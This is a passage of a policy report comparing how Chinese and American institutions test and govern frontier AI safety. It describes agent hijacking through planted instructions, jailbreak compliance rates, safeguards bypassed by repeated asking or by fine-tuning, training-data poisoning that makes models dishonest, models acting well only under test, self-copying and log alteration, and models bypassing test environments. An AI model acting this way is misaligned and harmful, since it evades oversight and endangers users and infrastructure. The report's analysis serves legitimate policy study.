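The Chinese companies average 0.74 and the American ones, counting Google DeepMind, 1.78. But the gap between Anthropic and xAI, which operate under the same national government, is about twice the gap between the two averages. Mistral comes last despite being based in a democracy. Political system therefore cannot fully explain a low grade. FLI treats weak safety practice as a global problem.

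China's political system could still be part of the explanation, because no Chinese company came close to the top three. But the three leaders also sell access to models whose weights they mostly keep private, while Zhipu, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral all compete by giving weights away. In *Beyond DeepSeek*, Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues trace China's turn to open weights to after late 2022, when American chip controls and the launch of ChatGPT left its developers trying to catch up. A company trying to catch up has less money for safety research and more reason to release quickly under any political system.

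The grades also depend on what each company makes public. Zhipu answered FLI's survey, but Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral did not. When Chinese companies file a chatbot with regulators, they submit a safety report that FLI's reviewers cannot see. A centralised state could in principle know far more about its developers than anyone can learn from a public index. But the standard for these reports does not require tests for dangerous capabilities, so the reports probably would not improve the Chinese grades for risk assessment much.

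FLI has campaigned for years for strong action against catastrophic risk, and several of its reviewers share that outlook. This may make their grades harsh, but it gives them no obvious reason to favour American companies, which they also criticise severely. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open-weight developers, whose customers can add safety controls to suit their own needs. That argument is reasonable for a bank that wants a cautious chatbot, but a person who downloads a model to plan an attack will not add such controls.

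### Concordia's Risk Monitor

Company ratings mostly measure what a developer does and discloses, while Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform measures the models themselves. It covers four dangers (cyberattack, biological weapons, chemical weapons and loss of control) and combines two kinds of test for each. Capability tests measure how much a model could contribute to the harm, and safety tests measure how well it refuses or avoids doing so. A model's Risk Index rises with its capability score and falls with its safety score.

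A simplified index shows how this works:

risk = capability × (1 − safety)

Suppose model A has a capability score of 80 and a safety score of 0.9. Its risk is 80 × 0.1, or 8. Model B has a capability score of 50 and a safety score of 0.6, so its risk is 50 × 0.4, or 20. Model B is less capable but more dangerous because its safeguards are worse, assuming users cannot remove the safeguards.

An early edition of the results, *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, compared models released over the previous year. The highest Risk Index any model had reached rose by 31% for cyberattack, 38% for biological risks, 17% for chemical risks and 50% for loss of control. These figures cover only the worst model in each area, and the average could have changed differently. OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models had low indices throughout. The indices for DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and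 MiniMax spiked early and then fell in some areas, which suggests that at least some Chinese developers improved their safeguards faster than their models gained dangerous abilities.

In May 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control was stagnating. Developers can use thousands of examples to train a model to refuse requests for a nerve agent. It is harder to write examples that stop a model from deceiving its operators, partly because a model may behave well only when it recognises a test. In August, after launching version 2.0 of the platform, Concordia reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Some of that rise could come from changes to the tests, since the new version may not measure the same things as the old one.

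Concordia is based partly in Beijing and co-wrote Shanghai AI Laboratory's risk framework with the laboratory, so it has reasons to be tactful towards Chinese developers. That makes its finding that American models had the steadiest safety record more credible.

### Testers close to the state

CAICT, the MIIT's think tank, publishes test results but usually without naming the models. In July 2025 it tested 15 open-weight Chinese models, which AI Safety in China describes as coding models. Ding (2026), in *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, reports that two came from DeepSeek, nine from Alibaba and four from Zhipu. CAICT rated one model "controllable", three low risk and nine medium risk, which leaves two in higher categories.

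These tests covered a small part of catastrophic risk. According to Concordia's newsletter, in February 2026 CAICT released a broader benchmark that adds deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. In the first results that year, agents running on phones and other personal devices seldom produced harmful content, but many failed to refuse unsafe or malicious tasks. Such an agent could still pass filing, which mainly tests answers. CAICT's plans for the first half of 2026 covered only some of the new categories, and Concordia could not tell when results on the frontier risks would appear.

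Leaving out names may help CAICT persuade more companies to take part, but it also removes much of the pressure on them to improve, because customers cannot avoid a risky model without knowing which one it is. CAICT's parent ministry exists partly to promote the industry, so it has little reason to embarrass a leading company.

Shanghai AI Laboratory tests for a wider range of dangers. It uses "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" as thresholds at which a developer should suspend development or deployment. In 2025 it evaluated models in seven areas and found that none had crossed a red line:

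- *Cyberattack and uncontrolled AI research:* No model had crossed even the yellow line.
- *Self-replication and deception:* Most models were below the yellow line, but some reasoning models had crossed it.
- *Persuasion:* Most models had crossed the yellow line.
- *Biological and chemical risks:* The laboratory could not rule out that most models had crossed the yellow line.

Those models are now well out of date. In a later round, the laboratory tested hacking in 17 more complex scenarios and found that newer reasoning models were much better at persuasion. It also found that contaminating 1–5% of a model's training data could make the model dishonest in unrelated subjects.

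The laboratory builds its own AI models and set the risk thresholds for its tests, so others need to confirm its reassuring results. Its influence on policy is growing. In March 2026 TC260 set up a working group on AI safety standards and appointed Zhou Bowen, the laboratory's director, to lead it. At the first meeting he called for standards that anticipate frontier risks. Some of the laboratory's tests could eventually become part of the standards that Chinese companies follow.

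### Twelve times as likely to obey an attacker

Agents based on DeepSeek are 12 times more likely than their American counterparts to follow malicious instructions, according to *Red Lines*, Remler's (2026) report for the think tank Center for a New American Security. This comparison has become a common argument in Washington, where the think tank is based.

The figure matches a result that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, published in September 2025. CAISI was studying "agent hijacking", in which an agent follows instructions that an attacker has planted in the material it is working on. For example, an agent asked to summarise a user's emails might obey an email from an attacker telling it to send him her passwords. CAISI planted instructions like this in a simulated environment, where hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware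 and passed on login details.

CAISI had tested three DeepSeek models. The 12-fold figure is an average for R1-0528, a May 2025 model that CAISI considered the most secure of the three, compared with the American frontier models in the same test. Remler's summary omits these details, so it seems to describe DeepSeek's models in general, although the company had released newer ones by June 2026. A reader could also take the summary to mean that DeepSeek's agents comply with criminals' requests, when CAISI was measuring whether an attacker could divert an agent from an honest user's task. Nor can a reader tell from the ratio alone how common the failure is, because 12% is 12 times 1% and 60% is 12 times 5%.

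The same evaluation also tested how the models responded to openly malicious requests, which bears more directly on catastrophic misuse. CAISI used a common "jailbreak", a way of wording a prompt to get around a model's safeguards. R1-0528 complied with 94% of the requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI had an interest in the outcome, but a difference that large is unlikely to be an accident of the test. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan had called for evaluations of Chinese models, and the Commerce Secretary used the results to warn against relying on foreign AI.

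Remler, who used to work on AI policy at the State Department, also has a point of view. He argues that Chinese AI governance is an instrument of political control and "not about safety in the Western sense". That is hard to reconcile with the growing attention to loss of control in TC260's frameworks. But he fairly complains that most rigorous testing has concentrated on American developers, and that the Commerce Department had published only three assessments of Chinese models, each weeks or months late.

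British evidence also suggests that DeepSeek's safeguards are weak. *AI Under Heaven—01*, a newsletter issue from July 2026, reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) could get past its safeguards on hacking simply by asking again. Any test that counts single answers can understate this risk. Suppose a model refuses a harmful request 95% of the time, the pass mark in China's filing test. If each attempt is independent, someone who asks 14 times has about a 51% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁴) of getting an answer. Real attempts are not fully independent, since a model may refuse some questions every time, but a 95% pass mark still offers little protection against a user who keeps asking.

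American safeguards also fail. UK AISI has found ways around the safeguards of every system it has tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, although the strongest safeguards took its experts much longer to break. The institute also found that models now outperform experts with doctorates at answering open-ended chemistry and biology questions and at solving problems in laboratory work. The time it takes to break safeguards matters more as models become more useful to attackers. On the published evidence, the leading American companies' safeguards take much longer to break than DeepSeek's.

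### What a downloaded model leaves behind

Companies train chatbots to refuse certain requests. Separate software on their servers can also scan questions and answers, block the dangerous ones and suspend the user. Someone who downloads a model's weights gets the trained refusals but not this software.

In its *Nature* paper, DeepSeek rated R1's built-in safety as moderate, about the same as that of an OpenAI model from May 2024, and as considerably better when combined with the company's external risk controls. CAISI ran the DeepSeek models from downloaded weights, so it tested them without those controls. This is the right way to test what a criminal could do with the models on his own computer, but it is a weaker measure of the safety of DeepSeek's public chatbot.

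Users can also remove most built-in refusals with a modest amount of further training, without making the model less capable. In the simplified risk index, removing the safeguards reduces the safety score to zero:

| Model | Risk with safeguards | Risk without safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| A: capability 80, safety 0.9 | 8 | 80 |
| B: capability 50, safety 0.6 | 20 | 50 |

Model A goes from the safer of the two to the more dangerous. For an open-weight model, a good refusal score therefore mostly indicates protection against careless or impatient users, while the capability score is a better guide to what a determined group could do. Moonshot's approach is more promising in this respect, because a model that never learned an attack technique cannot reveal it after someone strips out its refusals. Others could still teach it the missing material, but they would need the data, skill and computing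 power.

These differences also make it hard to tell from the tests whether Chinese officials privately require safeguards against weapons. In CAISI's results, DeepSeek's built-in safeguards look too weak to have been required, but officials might have required the filters on the company's servers instead. To find out, researchers would have to ask the same public chatbots in China about both weapons and forbidden politics, with the filters running, and repeat each question many times.

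## Surveillance and weak privacy protection: what they detect and what they miss

When someone in China asks a chatbot for help with a weapon, the software that blocks the answer can also identify the user to the company, which may have to tell the authorities. This could give a centralised state an advantage in catching people who misuse AI. The size of the advantage depends on where the first sign of each danger appears.

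### The duties that make users traceable

Companies in China must verify their customers' identities, keep logs, report illegal use and cooperate with investigators. Article 23 of the amended Cybersecurity Law, which Eduverse's *网络安全法(2025修正)* reproduces, sets the minimum period for keeping network logs. Article 14 of the 2023 generative AI measures, available in translation from CYRILLA, contains the duty to report illegal content. According to Human Rights Watch's *China* (2026), a draft Cybercrime Law that the Ministry of Public Security published in January 2026 would add to these duties:

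| Duty | Binding now | Proposed in the draft Cybercrime Law |
|---|---|---|
| Verify identity | Telecoms, internet and banking companies register customers under their real names | Repeat the check when an account behaves abnormally |
| Keep records | Network operators keep logs for at least six months | Monitor users' behaviour constantly |
| Report | AI companies report illegal content, and users who break the law | Report a broad range of behaviour to the police, including AI-generated "rumours" |
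| Assist the state | Companies cooperate when police and security agencies collect data for investigations | Decrypt data for the police on broad national security grounds |

NPC Observer's *Cybercrime Prevention and Control Law of the People's Republic of China* lists the draft law as not yet enacted. In *New PRC Cybercrime Law Heralds Digital Iron Curtain*, Nie (2026) expects the legislature to pass it by late 2027, perhaps after softening some details.

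Even the binding duties leave gaps. A network log may record an account, a time and a connection but not what the user typed. A company must report users only once it discovers that they are breaking the law, so the duty does not cover a request that nobody recognised as dangerous.

### A privacy law that binds companies more than the state

China's Personal Information Protection Law covers both companies and state bodies, but the penalties are very different. Suppose a chatbot company and a city police bureau both collect face scans without a lawful need. Under Article 66, as translated in DigiChina's *Personal Information Protection Law of the People’s Republic of China* (2021), regulators can fine the company up to 50 million yuan (about $7 million) or 5% of its yearly revenue in a grave case, and can bar its managers from senior posts. Under Article 68, the police bureau pays no fine,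 but a higher office or a regulator orders it to correct the problem, and the officials responsible face discipline.

State bodies must normally tell people that they are collecting their data, but Article 35 exempts them when giving notice would impede their duties. Article 26 allows cameras and identity recognition in public places to safeguard public security. The law forbids state bodies to collect more than their duties require, but it leaves enforcement largely to other parts of the same state.

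Meanwhile, the rules for companies are getting stricter. On 7 August 2026 the CAC published draft rules for companies that hold very large amounts of personal data, according to Reed Smith's *China proposes enhanced data protection rules for large-scale personal information handlers* (2026). China Briefing reports that a company with data on more than 10 million people would have to register with the CAC and set up an oversight committee of at least seven members, mostly outsiders. The committee would check how the company protects personal data but would not be tasked with looking for dangerous AI capabilities. Still, the draft suggests that regulators are willing to put outside overseers into large companies, and a rule on AI safety could require the same.

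### Where the first warning sign appears

Whether it helps to watch the population depends on the danger:

| Danger | First likely warning sign | First to see it | Does watching the population help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user asks a company's chatbot for help with a weapon | The conversation | The company | Yes, to find the person once the company has noticed |
| A criminal runs a downloaded model on private hardware | An order for DNA, chemicals or equipment | Suppliers and laboratories | A little, if the police already suspect someone |
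| A model misbehaves inside its developer's systems | Unexplained network traffic or use of computing power | The developer's engineers | No |

Real-name registration can quickly connect an account to a person once a company notices that the user wants to grow a pathogen. Without it, the account might lead only to a false name and a disposable email address. But the user's intent can be hard to notice because a biology student and an attacker can ask almost the same question. An attacker can also spread his questions over several days and chatbots so that no single conversation looks alarming.

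Political monitoring can make dangerous users harder to find. China Media Project examined sample test questions that one of the bodies behind China's filing standard helped write. The questions treat efforts to preserve Uyghur culture as a threat to national unity. A company that screens its users' prompts for such subjects will flag many harmless people, which leaves its reviewers less time for the few who are dangerous.

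If a criminal runs a downloaded model at home, no company sees the conversation. The state may see the download, but many programmers download the same model, and network records do not show what he asks it. Bostrom's case for preventive policing applies best to this kind of attacker, but watching everyone would produce many false alarms. Suppose 100 people in a population of 1.4 billion are planning an attack, and an AI system flags 99% of them and 0.1% of everyone else. It will flag 99 attackers and about 1.4 million innocent people, so about one in 14,000 of the people it flags is planning an attack.

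Now suppose that ten of the attackers order synthetic DNA, and an equally accurate system checks only the 100,000 customers who place such orders. It flags about ten attackers and 100 innocent customers, so roughly one in 11 of the people flagged is an attacker. Although the numbers are invented, investigators could interview 110 people but not 1.4 million. An open state can run the same check on DNA orders without watching anyone else.

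An attacker could avoid this check by finding a careless foreign supplier or choosing a weapon that needs no synthetic DNA. A cyberattack needs no laboratory supplies, so the resource to watch is computing power. The largest open-weight models need several specialised chips, and a criminal might have to rent them from a cloud company that can check his identity. Smaller models run on an ordinary computer, so the last reliable point of control is the decision whether to release their weights.

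Cameras and identity checks are useless when a model misbehaves inside its developer's systems, for example by copying itself to another server, because no citizen has done anything. The most relevant rule, Article 23, requires logs of how a network operates to be kept for six months. These could help investigators reconstruct what the model did, but someone would have to read them in time to stop it, and a capable model might alter them.

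The police may soon have clearer powers to inspect such systems. Cooley lists draft measures on police supervision and inspection of cyberspace, released for public comment in November 2025. Officers who usually look for fraud or forbidden content would need AI specialists to interpret what they found. Developers could instead send certain readings directly to central testers, much as the automated pollution monitors bypassed local officials.

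### American developers watch their users too

Privacy law in open states does not prevent developers from looking for dangerous users, so it is not the main obstacle to AI safety. The leading American developers already forbid the use of their models for weapons and hacking, scan conversations for violations and have staff review some of the results.

In September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious activity on its coding tool, Claude Code. It concluded that a Chinese state-sponsored group was using the tool to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The hackers had broken the work into innocent-looking tasks and told the model they were testing defences. Over about ten days, Anthropic closed their accounts, warned affected organisations and contacted the authorities. By then a few of the intrusions had succeeded.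 Anthropic described the case in November but published little technical evidence that outsiders could use to check its claims.

American privacy law did not stop Anthropic from examining its own service. The United States has no comprehensive federal privacy law, and companies may voluntarily give users' messages to the authorities in a life-threatening emergency. Chinese companies have similar freedom to look for misuse, since Article 13 of the Personal Information Protection Law lets them process personal data without consent when a legal duty requires it.

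Strict identity checks could still help. Wang recounts that in February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using large numbers of fraudulent accounts to extract its models' outputs. Real-name registration would have made those accounts harder to open. It would probably be less effective against a government's own hackers, who can obtain false identities and have little to fear from their own country's surveillance.

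Other obstacles matter more to American developers than privacy law. Some business contracts prevent the developer from keeping the customer's conversations, so it cannot search them later for an attack it missed. A government could restrict such contracts without reading everyone's messages itself. And no developer can monitor how people use a model they have downloaded, whatever the law allows.

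### Facial recognition and protest

The best statistical evidence on the effects of Chinese surveillance concerns protest. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combined news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 with a database of almost three million government contracts. The researchers matched the contracts against a list of 7,837 Chinese facial-recognition companies, 1,095 of which had won at least one contract from the police or other security agencies. They compared prefectures, the administrative areas below provinces, from quarter to quarter.

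One study found that when unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much a quantity typically varies), police purchases of facial recognition rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Purchases were only slightly higher before the unrest, which suggests that the police were mainly reacting to it.

Some other change in a prefecture, such as rapid growth, could have caused both the unrest and the purchases. Beraja and colleagues therefore looked at unrest that depended on the weather, since a thunderstorm can affect whether people gather but gives the police no reason to buy software. From 18 weather measures, an algorithm chose the combinations that best predicted local unrest, taking into account whether unrest occurred elsewhere in China that day. Unrest predicted this way had a larger effect on purchases, about 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

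To find out whether the technology suppressed unrest, they compared how places with more and less of it responded to weather that favours protest. In simplified form, their result is:

change in unrest = (0.92 − 0.23 × *A*) × *W*

Here *W* measures how much the weather favours unrest, and *A* measures how much facial recognition the local police have accumulated compared with the average. Both, like unrest itself, are measured in standard deviations. With an average amount of the technology (*A* = 0), a one-unit rise in *W* adds 0.92 units of unrest. With one more unit of the technology (*A* = 1), it adds 0.69, a quarter less. Beraja and colleagues estimate a reduction of half where police had also accumulated more high-resolution cameras.

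Cameras without facial recognition had no such effect. Facial recognition bought by public hospitals, schools and banks had none either, so the explanation is probably not that better-run cities buy more technology and also have less unrest. But the estimate of a quarter is imprecise, and it is statistically significant at the usual 5% level only when the researchers account for population. Censorship could also distort the news reports, although the results were similar for more and less politically sensitive kinds of unrest. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that China's stability is mainly due to AI.

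Protests are an unusually good target for facial recognition because they take place in public and need many people, and because the police can identify participants in one protest before the next. Someone planning an attack with a pathogen may work alone, indoors and without a criminal record, so success against protests is weak evidence that the police would find them.

Surveillance also boosted the AI industry. Companies that won their first police contract after a period of high unrest released about ten more software products within two years, an increase of 48.6%. These included products for commercial customers, and the companies became about three times as likely to begin exporting. Beraja and colleagues found no sign that companies without contracts did worse as a result. In related work, three of these researchers found that data received through government contracts also helps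 companies develop commercial products.

This gives the security agencies a reason to want the AI industry to advance quickly, even though they might one day have to restrain it. But the estimates come from facial-recognition companies in the 2010s, and developers of frontier models may depend much less on police contracts.

### The Log4j flaw

A state that tightly controls who may know about a technical danger can end up less informed itself. Since September 2021, a regulation has required companies in China to report flaws in their own software to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT). It only encourages them to report flaws in other people's software, according to the South China Morning Post.

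Chen Zhaojun, a Chinese engineer at Alibaba Cloud, found one of the most serious software flaws in years. The flaw was in Log4j, a free component that records events in other programs, and it let attackers take control of computers all over the world. Chen reported it on 24 November 2021 to the Apache Software Foundation, whose volunteers maintain Log4j, according to ZDNet's *Chinese regulators suspend Alibaba Cloud over failure to report Log4j vulnerability*. A computer scientist quoted by Asia Financial praised Chen for reporting the flaw privately, which allowed the volunteers to release a fix by 6 December, several days before the flaw became public.

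China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) learned of the Log4j flaw from a third party on 9 December, according to Tech Newsday's *Alibaba Cloud Suspended In China Due To Failure In Reporting Log4j Flaw* (2021). The ministry suspended an information-sharing partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not told it about the flaw first.

Chen had followed the usual practice among security engineers of first telling the people who can repair a flaw. The regulation did not clearly require Alibaba to report a flaw in someone else's software, though the partnership may have created further expectations. The MIIT's complaint was reasonable, because it could have used the 15 days between the two reports to prepare banks and power companies. But an engineer who fears punishment for telling the wrong person first may tell nobody or stop looking for flaws.

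Later rules have increased this pressure. The amended Cybersecurity Law raised the penalties for disclosing flaws without authorisation, according to datenschutz notizen. Nie writes that the draft Cybercrime Law would require anyone testing the defences of a critical system to get permission from the authorities or the network's operator, and to notify the police five working days in advance. Nie suspects that the state wants to learn of flaws first so that it can use them for espionage. The draft would give the security agencies the opportunity to do so, but it does not prove that this is the state's motive.

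These rules will matter more as AI gets better at finding flaws, because maintainers, many of them abroad, need to hear about each flaw before attackers do. It is also unclear how the rules would apply to a weakness in an AI model itself, such as a hidden tendency to deceive its operators. An outside researcher who found one might not know whom to tell, or whether they could legally publish it.

### Whistleblowers on paper and in practice

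Employees may notice dangers that cameras and logs miss, and several Chinese laws encourage people to report them. The constitution gives citizens the right to report misconduct by officials and forbids retaliation. The Cybersecurity Law lets anyone report a threat to network security and requires the authorities to keep the person's identity confidential. The Work Safety Law provides for rewards to people who report serious hazards.

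All of these provisions concern reports to the authorities. An engineer who warned a journalist or a foreign researcher would have much less protection and might be accused of leaking trade or state secrets. Even a private warning can be risky. Wuhan police reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for one, and although they withdrew the reprimand after a central government investigation found it improper, he had already died of COVID-19.

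Surveillance makes it harder to send a warning anonymously. Real-name registration can connect a message to its author, and Nie reads the draft Cybercrime Law as banning tools that evade monitoring, such as virtual private networks and end-to-end encrypted messaging. The system that helps police find an attacker could also help them find an engineer who revealed that a favoured company's model was dangerous. If engineers expect to be identified, the state may lose its earliest source of information about what happens inside a developer's systems.

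### The claimed benefit and the known costs

Beraja and colleagues, Human Rights Watch and Nie do not describe any case in which state surveillance averted a serious AI danger, but none of them set out to find one, and the police might keep a success secret to protect their methods. Surveillance could plausibly help, though this is unproven. The most plausible case is one where a company has already flagged a user and the police need to find that person quickly.

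The harms are much better documented. Human Rights Watch argues that real-name registration discourages people from speaking freely. It warns that under the draft law the police could blacklist people from basic services, such as buying a phone SIM card, with no clear way to get off the list. Offences such as "disrupting online order" are vague enough to cover legitimate speech. Nie adds that the police could detain offenders for up to 15 days without taking them to court. Wang cites research from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute that found China is using language models in minority languages to deepen its surveillance of ethnic minorities.

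Human Rights Watch campaigns against such laws and Nie strongly criticises the government, so both emphasise the worst ways officials could use the draft. Human Rights Watch accepts that the draft also addresses real crimes, such as fraud. The harshest provisions are not yet law, but real-name registration, log-keeping and police access to company data already are.

Most measures that would detect an AI danger early do not require mass surveillance or weak privacy protection. Developers can monitor their own chatbots, suppliers can screen DNA orders, and inspectors can examine a developer's logs without the state identifying every internet user. Mass surveillance mainly helps the state find a person faster after somebody else has noticed the danger. In an urgent case, an open state could get much of that speed from a quick court order.

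## Case reports from 2026: how the state responded to new dangers

In 2026, Chinese officials had to deal with a popular AI agent full of security flaws, American models that were unusually good at hacking, and a Chinese open-weight model that got around a foreign test environment. They also proposed limits on exporting AI technology. The dates of these four episodes show how long each response took and whether enforcement followed.

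### OpenClaw

OpenClaw, an AI agent that people install on their own computers or on rented cloud servers, spread rapidly in China in early 2026. Such an agent often has access to its user's files and accounts, so an attacker who takes control of it can reach them too.

According to Concordia AI, the official response came in stages. On 5 February, the MIIT's vulnerability database warned of "relatively high security risks" in some versions of OpenClaw. About 40 days later, in mid-March, CNCERT described specific dangers: hidden instructions in web pages could make the agent leak data, some plugins were malicious, and the agent could misunderstand what its user wanted. A week after that, the Ministry of State Security published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", named after OpenClaw's lobster mascot, and warned that the agent could spread misinformation.

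A topic about the manual drew over a million views on the social network RedNote, and people forwarded a *People's Daily* report on CNCERT's warning more than 100,000 times. CNCERT then wrote separate advice for ordinary users, businesses, cloud providers and developers. TC260 drafted a guide to the agent, from installation to removal. Researchers from CAICT and two universities disclosed a vulnerability and published a fix. The AI Industry Alliance concentrated on testing cloud platforms, which is easier than reaching every user.

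In May, 85 to 115 days after the first warning, the CAC and two other bodies issued their policy on agents. OpenClaw was probably only part of the reason, because China was already drafting standards for agents before the warnings began. Concordia does not mention the authorities punishing any company or user over OpenClaw.

Officials spoke earlier and in more detail than they had in Wuhan in January 2020. Their task was also easier, because independent researchers could examine the software and officials could warn the public without admitting a mistake.

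### American models that can hack

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The Chinese government had no power over Anthropic and little chance to study its best models. On 12 June the US Commerce Department blocked foreigners from using a later version, Mythos 5, according to RANE (2026), a risk intelligence company.

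Outsiders heard conflicting accounts of how seriously Chinese officials took the news. In ChinaTalk's May conversation *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, Sheehan said that some officials reportedly saw Mythos as another cyber problem of the kind they had handled for years, while others seemed shaken. He had the impression that the Americans, rather than the Chinese, had put AI safety on the agenda for that month's summit.

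Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, issued a public warning on 13 September, about five months after Anthropic's announcement. The Straits Times reports that he said in a government outlet that Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could seriously threaten the computer systems behind China's essential services. He also called for stronger AI security in general. TC260 released version 3.0 of its framework the next day, but no binding rule on defending infrastructure against such models is publicly known.

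Power companies may well have heard of the threat before Chen's essay appeared, since an intelligence service can warn them privately. If they first learned of it from the essay, the five-month delay was dangerous. Xi was due in Washington ten days after the essay came out, so it may also have had a diplomatic purpose.

When the minister warned about American models, China had already faced a similar danger from one of its own for at least 68 days. RANE reported on 7 July that Zhipu's GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that anyone could download, was almost as good as Mythos at finding vulnerabilities.

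Chinese officials worry less than American ones about individuals who misuse AI. Sheehan tentatively attributes this to China not feeling threatened by foreign terrorists in the way the United States does, and to its fears centring on the American government. Julian Gewirtz, a former China director at the US National Security Council, disagreed in the same conversation, saying that the Party plans for worst cases more than any other regime he can think of. He attributed its lower concern about chemical and biological misuse to assumptions about how much AI adds to what attackers can already do, and thought those assumptions might be changing.

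Five months later, China's commerce ministry cited attacks by "non-state actors" as a reason to control AI exports. Either official thinking had shifted since May or Sheehan's explanation was too simple.

### Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what it has learned. The Wire China (2026) reports that within a day Kimi K3 had overtaken Anthropic's Fable 5 on a widely watched coding leaderboard, a first for a Chinese model. On 17 July Xi told the World AI Conference to seize a "rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source". In the same speech, he warned about the speed of AI.

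In August, K3 bypassed a test environment at the UK's AI Security Institute, according to The Straits Times. Its weights had already been public for 16 to 46 days, so the discovery came too late to affect the release.

No Chinese regulator is publicly known to have commented on the British result, questioned Moonshot about it or restricted K3. The CAC official who warned on 1 September about models that bypass test environments may have been referring to K3, or to OpenAI's agents, which had done something similar in July. There is also no well-documented case of anyone misusing K3, but this is only slightly reassuring because a person who runs a model on private hardware leaves little evidence.

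Moonshot itself responded in October, about 100 days after K3's release, by announcing the limits on hacking skills in K3.1 Pro. These limits did not affect the copies of K3 that people had already downloaded.

Sheehan suggests why a Chinese developer might overlook such a danger before release. In May he said that Chinese companies' tests for frontier risks were far below the American level. He argued that Chinese companies do little voluntary testing because they have so many government requirements to meet, while American companies have had few legal duties and have put more effort into their own tests. If he is right, the filing system may have drawn developers' attention away from the dangers it doesn't cover.

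### Beijing's case for and against open weights

Open weights have helped Chinese companies catch up. ChinaTalk writes that the companies gave up revenue in return for trust, brand recognition and users around the world. Tech Policy Press notes that they have too few advanced chips to serve many customers while training their next models. If a company publishes its weights, users can supply the computing power themselves. Foreigners who build products on Alibaba's Qwen may later buy Chinese cloud services, and cheap Chinese models put pressure on expensive American ones.

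Open models also give the government influence. According to the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, they support China's domestic chip industry and carry its technical standards into developing countries. Free models also give China something useful to offer countries in the World AI Cooperation Organization. Twenty-nine countries became founding members in Shanghai in July, and the organization aims to close the "intelligence gap" between rich and poor countries.

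Chinese developers also defend open models on safety grounds, pointing out that security teams can inspect them and adapt them for defence. They gained a good example after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The Straits Times reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to analyse the attack because American models, which had tighter restrictions, were less useful.

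Attackers can adapt the same models. TC260 acknowledged in 2025 that open-source models make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones, but the only remedy it proposed was to better assess how security flaws spread from such models. The Carnegie Endowment found this unsatisfying. Concordia describes a more concrete proposal by Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe, two legal scholars at Tongji University. Before K3's release, they wrote that open models did not urgently need regulation but that a jump in capability could quickly change this. They found that China had no adequate way to assess the risks of open models or track where they spread, and proposed a permanent centre to do this. The centre would treat models differently depending on their capability and potential spread, with the strictest category for those that would be a serious threat if misused.

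The Jamestown Foundation thinks Beijing may introduce "tiered governance" of this kind. Most models could then stay open while officials held back a few. The hardest cases would be models like K3, since the abilities that win users abroad can also make a model useful to attackers. Officials would also have to decide before publication, with much less evidence than outside testers gather afterwards.

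### What Announcement 48 covers

On 7 July Reuters reported that officials had met AI companies to discuss export limits on advanced models, possibly including open-weight ones. On 16 October the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology published Announcement 48. It proposes adding 40 technologies to a catalogue of those that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. Of the 23 that concern AI, the draft would ban the export of six and require licences for the other 17, according to the Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal.

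Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) lists proposed bans on AI that generates and disguises malicious code capable of attacking critical infrastructure, models trained on what China classifies as "core data", and high-performance agents for defence or core government systems. Tools that help find software vulnerabilities would need a licence.

A licence would also be necessary for the core technology of a large model, including its weights, if the model met any one of three conditions:

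- *Computing power:* Its training took at least 10²⁶ calculations. ChinaTalk found no released Chinese model above this level as of 20 October. The largest had used about 2 × 10²⁵, a fifth as much.
- *Size:* It has at least 2 trillion parameters. Four Chinese models did, including K3.
- *Rank:* It is among the world's top ten on measures such as performance, usage, safety or training efficiency.

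The size condition matters because many Chinese models use only a small share of their parameters at a time, which saves computing power. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, as its name indicates, has 2.4 trillion parameters but uses about 95 billion of them, or 4%. A limit based only on computing power would miss such models, but a developer could avoid the size limit by building a model just below it.

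Whether a model counts as an export depends on how it reaches foreigners. The draft and the ministry's explanations, as Jincheng Tongda & Neal, The Straits Times and AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) describe them, would treat a model that meets one of the conditions as follows:

| How foreigners get the model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Through an online connection to the company's service | Outside the controls |
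| As weights that are already public | Outside the controls |
| As newly published open weights | Apparently an export, with an automatic licence planned |
| On overseas servers that the Chinese company owns | An export, possibly with an automatic licence |
| As weights licensed to a foreign customer | An export that needs a licence |

Open weights could therefore count as exports, but the government does not seem to want to stop companies from publishing them. Concordia AI headed its analysis of the controls "not the end of open weight". If an automatic licence works as its name suggests, the ministry would learn of a release without a real opportunity to refuse it. ChinaTalk points out that the exemption for public weights gives companies a reason to publish large models before the list is final.

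The licences and bans are only proposals, but the duty to register exports took effect on 16 October. It applies when a company transfers ownership of a listed technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad or comes under foreign control, and the ministry can add other cases. It also covers exports already under way on that date. It is unclear whether companies must register before publishing weights for anyone to download. The registration form includes an item on exports without a contract, which may refer to open-source releases, according to ChinaTalk.

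The ministry accepted comments until 15 November. On 1 December, 46 days after the announcement, *China Moves To Expand Export Controls* (2026), by the Korean law firm Yulchon, still described the list as a draft.

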